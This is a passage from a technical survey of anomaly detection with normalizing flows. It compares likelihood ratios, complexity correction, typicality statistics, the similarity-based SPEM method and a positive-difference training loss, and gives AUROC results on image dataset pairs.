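Every remedy must assume something about what anomalies look like. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that for any score that can give different inputs the same value, some anomalies have exactly the same distribution of scores as the normal data. For example, if the normal data follow a round Gaussian in two dimensions, the density depends only on distance from the centre. Anomalies that all lie in one direction, but have the same distribution of distances as the normal data, therefore can't be detected from their density.

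A likelihood ratio makes the assumption explicit. It divides the density p of the normal data by the density r of some background distribution, and flags inputs with a low ratio. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. The entropy of the anomalies also cancels on average, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta-\log r]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

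The background model R can be trained on randomly altered normal data or on a large collection of unrelated images. A complexity correction uses an image compressor such as PNG in place of R, so that images no longer look more normal just because they are simple. One weakness, which follows from the formula, is that anomalies look normal when R fits them badly, because KL(Q‖R) is then large.

Thresholding the ratio of normal density to background density at the right level gives the region that holds 95% of the normal data and as little background probability as possible. If the background is uniform, this region is an ordinary minimum-volume set. A quantile objective could therefore also target this region if it measured size by background probability instead of volume.

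Morningstar and colleagues instead compute several statistics of a trained model for each input and estimate how common those values are among normal data. This can identify an input as unusual even when its likelihood is ordinary.

Kim and Yoon propose an entropy-based correction called SPEM. A ResNet-152 classifier pretrained on ImageNet turns each image into features. SPEM finds the largest cosine similarity λ between the test image's features and those of any normal training image. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4(1 − λ) to the test image, and the flow scores the result. Unfamiliar images get more noise, which raises their entropy and lowers their density.

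Kim and Yoon compared these scores on ten pairs of datasets, using residual flows trained by likelihood. These are the AUROCs for three pairs, with the normal dataset named first, and a summary of all ten:

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Lowest of ten | Mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.979 | 0.016 | 0.61 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.69 |
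| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.77 |
| Typicality of the likelihood | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.969 | 0.363 | 0.84 |
| Several statistics combined | 0.892 | 0.405 | 0.992 | 0.405 | 0.86 |
| SPEM | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.98 |
| Similarity λ alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.99 |

The older corrections fix the well-known failure but do poorly on other pairs. The likelihood ratio does worst where plain likelihood was almost perfect. SPEM does well on all ten pairs, but the last row shows that its success comes from the similarity, which does as well or slightly better on nearly every pair without any flow. A version of SPEM that gives the flow noise scaled by the similarity, instead of the image, also reaches 0.994 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Kim and Yoon say they don't claim to beat the similarity alone.

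Kim and Yoon also tried the method with artificial similarities that separate the datasets only moderately. With SVHN as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, SPEM scored 0.816 and the similarity alone scored 0.759. They reasonably take this as evidence that the flow can contribute. But plain likelihood scored 0.997 on the same pair, so adding noise according to a poor similarity removed most of the flow's advantage over that similarity.

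### Changing the representation or the data

Training a flow on features from a pretrained network can improve its anomaly detection. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on 1,792 features from an ImageNet classifier, and the model trained on CIFAR-10 features detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 73%. The ranking was no longer reversed, but it was far from reliable. Models trained on SVHN or CelebA features came close to 100%. The features still had more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so the lower dimension probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The density still depends on the choice of coordinates, though, because rescaling the features changes it.

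Extra data can teach the flow what lies outside. Schmier, Koethe and Straehle (2022), in *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection using Normalizing Flows*, train a flow on pretrained features with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[-\log p_\theta(y)],$$

where p is the distribution of the normal data and q that of a broad, unlabelled collection of images. The loss raises the density of normal images and lowers that of the collection. They clamp the log density on the collection at a threshold, since the loss could otherwise fall without limit. In theory, the flow learns a density proportional to p − q wherever p is larger, and zero elsewhere.

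They prefer the difference to the ratio because ratios are unstable where both densities are small. Suppose p = 0.1 and q = 0.02 at a common kind of normal image, and a flow estimates p = 10⁻⁶ and q = 10⁻⁸ in a nearly empty region. The ratios p/q are 5 and 100, so the empty region looks more normal. The differences p − q are 0.08 and about 10⁻⁶, so the image correctly looks more normal. However, the difference depends on the coordinates, unlike the ratio, although the region where p exceeds q does not.

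The collection may contain some normal images and needn't match the anomalies exactly, but it must cover the places where anomalies are likely to appear. A quantile of the normal data alone can't identify those places. A combined objective could replace the average over normal images with QuantOD's quantile and keep the second term. The quantile would then shape the density at the edge of the normal data, while the extra images would keep it low farther away.
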